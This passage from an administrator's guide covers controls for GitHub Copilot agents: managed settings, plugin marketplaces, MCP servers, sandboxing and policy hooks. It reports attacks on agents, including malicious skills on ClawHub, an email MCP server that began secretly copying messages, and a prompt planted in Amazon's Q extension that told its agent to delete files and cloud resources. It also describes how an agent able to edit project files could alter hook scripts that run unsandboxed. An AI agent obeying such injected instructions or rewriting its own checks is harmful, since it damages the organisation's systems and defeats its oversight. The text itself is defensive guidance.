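Setting `features.computerUse` to `false` prevents everyone covered by the managed settings from enabling computer use. However, GitHub describes the setting only for Copilot CLI and the Copilot app. VS Code's guide for administrators lists a policy for turning off browser tools but none for computer use. The setting may also work in VS Code, since all three products share a runtime, but a company that needs the feature off should test this before relying on it.

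#### Harnesses that ignore the rules

Companies with managed settings lose access to the Claude and Codex harnesses by default because only the Copilot runtime enforces those settings. Even a telemetry rule is enough to disable the two harnesses, so an administrator who blocks a single plugin could unexpectedly remove Claude for a whole team.

Since version 1.147, companies have been able to allow either harness again with `vscode.allowedHarnesses`. Sessions in those harnesses run without Copilot's managed restrictions on permissions, the sandbox, MCP servers and plugins.

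### The risk of installing other people's additions

Bos (2026), a consultant at Xebia, argued in May that developers could pull instructions and whole programs from any repository "with very little or no central control". GitHub released the strict marketplace list six weeks later, which answers part of this criticism. But Bos was also concerned about skills installed with GitHub's command-line program, and about MCP servers in different editors. A marketplace rule doesn't cover a skill that someone copies straight into a project.

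Attackers have already used such packages. In early 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent. Many contained instructions for users to install malware presented as a prerequisite. ClawHub let almost anyone publish, so the rate is probably lower in marketplaces with stricter review. A strict list of approved marketplaces would block most such attacks. In VS Code, the policy `ChatStrictPluginOnlyCustomization` can also block skills, agents, instructions and MCP servers that developers add outside plugins.

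Approving a source once is not enough, though, because a later update can add malicious code. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, a server for sending email, had started secretly copying every message to the package's author. The previous 15 versions had been harmless, so a careful review of any of them would have found nothing wrong.

Several of Copilot's controls would have missed this. GitHub's sample settings allow a browser-testing server through the exact command `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`. Because `@latest` fetches the newest version, the program can change and still match the rule. A rule that names a fixed version would prevent that. The sandbox wouldn't have helped much either, because an email server needs network access to work.

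Plugins have a similar problem. An administrator can pin a marketplace to one exact revision of its repository and turn off its automatic updates. Plugins from the public package registries npm and PyPI never update automatically in VS Code. But even a pinned plugin can start a server with `@latest`, so reviewers should also check the commands inside the package.

Software from well-known publishers can also be compromised. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon's official Q extension for VS Code that instructed the extension's agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said that no customer resources were affected. The plugin settings don't cover ordinary VS Code extensions like that one. When an approved addition goes wrong inside a Copilot session, a company has to rely on limits on what the addition can do.

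The most useful limit on local MCP servers is the managed setting `sandboxMcpServers`, which makes them run in the sandbox. It has no effect on remote servers, which run on someone else's machines, so the company can protect its data from misuse by their operators only by not sending it.

Companies can also use hooks to watch or block agents' actions. Copilot runs a company's policy hooks outside the sandbox, so if a hook starts a script stored in the project, an agent that can edit the project can change code that later runs without restrictions. Companies should store the script where only administrators can change it. They also shouldn't rely on hooks alone to block dangerous commands, because a hook that takes too long lets the action proceed.

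### An administrator's decisions

Suppose the online shop now has 40 developers on Copilot Business, and they have asked for nearly everything released at Universe. The administrator wants the agents to have access to bug reports from Slack, but must keep customers' details from them.

| Request | Decision | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Slack and Microsoft Learn connectors | Allow these two | Allow Editor preview features, then add only these connectors to the list of permitted MCP servers |
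| Community plugins | Allow after review | A private company marketplace as the only entry in `strictKnownMarketplaces` |
| Tools for the stock database | Allow on a copy without customers' details | An MCP rule with the exact command and version |
| Phone control | Block for now | Set `ChatAgentHostGitHubEnvironments` to `false` |
| Computer use | Block except on the computer with the accounting program | Deliver `features.computerUse: false` to all the other computers |
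| Claude harness | Leave blocked | Omit `vscode.allowedHarnesses` |

The connectors are the only reason to allow preview features here. If the developers could manage without Slack, leaving previews off would be simpler and would also block phone control. oaoage reports that a company whose MCP list names each connector has to add new ones itself. This suits the administrator, since GitHub's Plaid connector won't be available until the company adds it.

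The private marketplace will take the most time, because someone has to read each plugin before adding it and again before accepting an update. With 40 developers, that might be an hour or two a week, which is reasonable if the list stays short. If nobody has the time, the administrator should offer fewer plugins, because developers will trust an approved list even if nobody checks it.

Even with phone control blocked, developers can reach a work computer through SSH or a dev tunnel, so the administrator has to decide separately whether to allow those. Blocking the Claude harness will be unpopular with anyone who prefers it, but they can still pick Claude models in Copilot sessions.

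The administrator tries the rules on one computer before applying them to everyone. VS Code's "Developer: Policy Diagnostics" command shows which values have reached that computer and where they came from. Microsoft warns that receiving a value doesn't prove that every harness enforces it, so the administrator also tries to install a plugin from an outside marketplace and to start an unlisted MCP server in a Copilot session. Both attempts should fail.

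Then the administrator tries to turn on computer use in VS Code. If that works, the managed setting isn't enforced there. The company has to either rely on a written rule for its developers or keep VS Code on an older version, without later security fixes.
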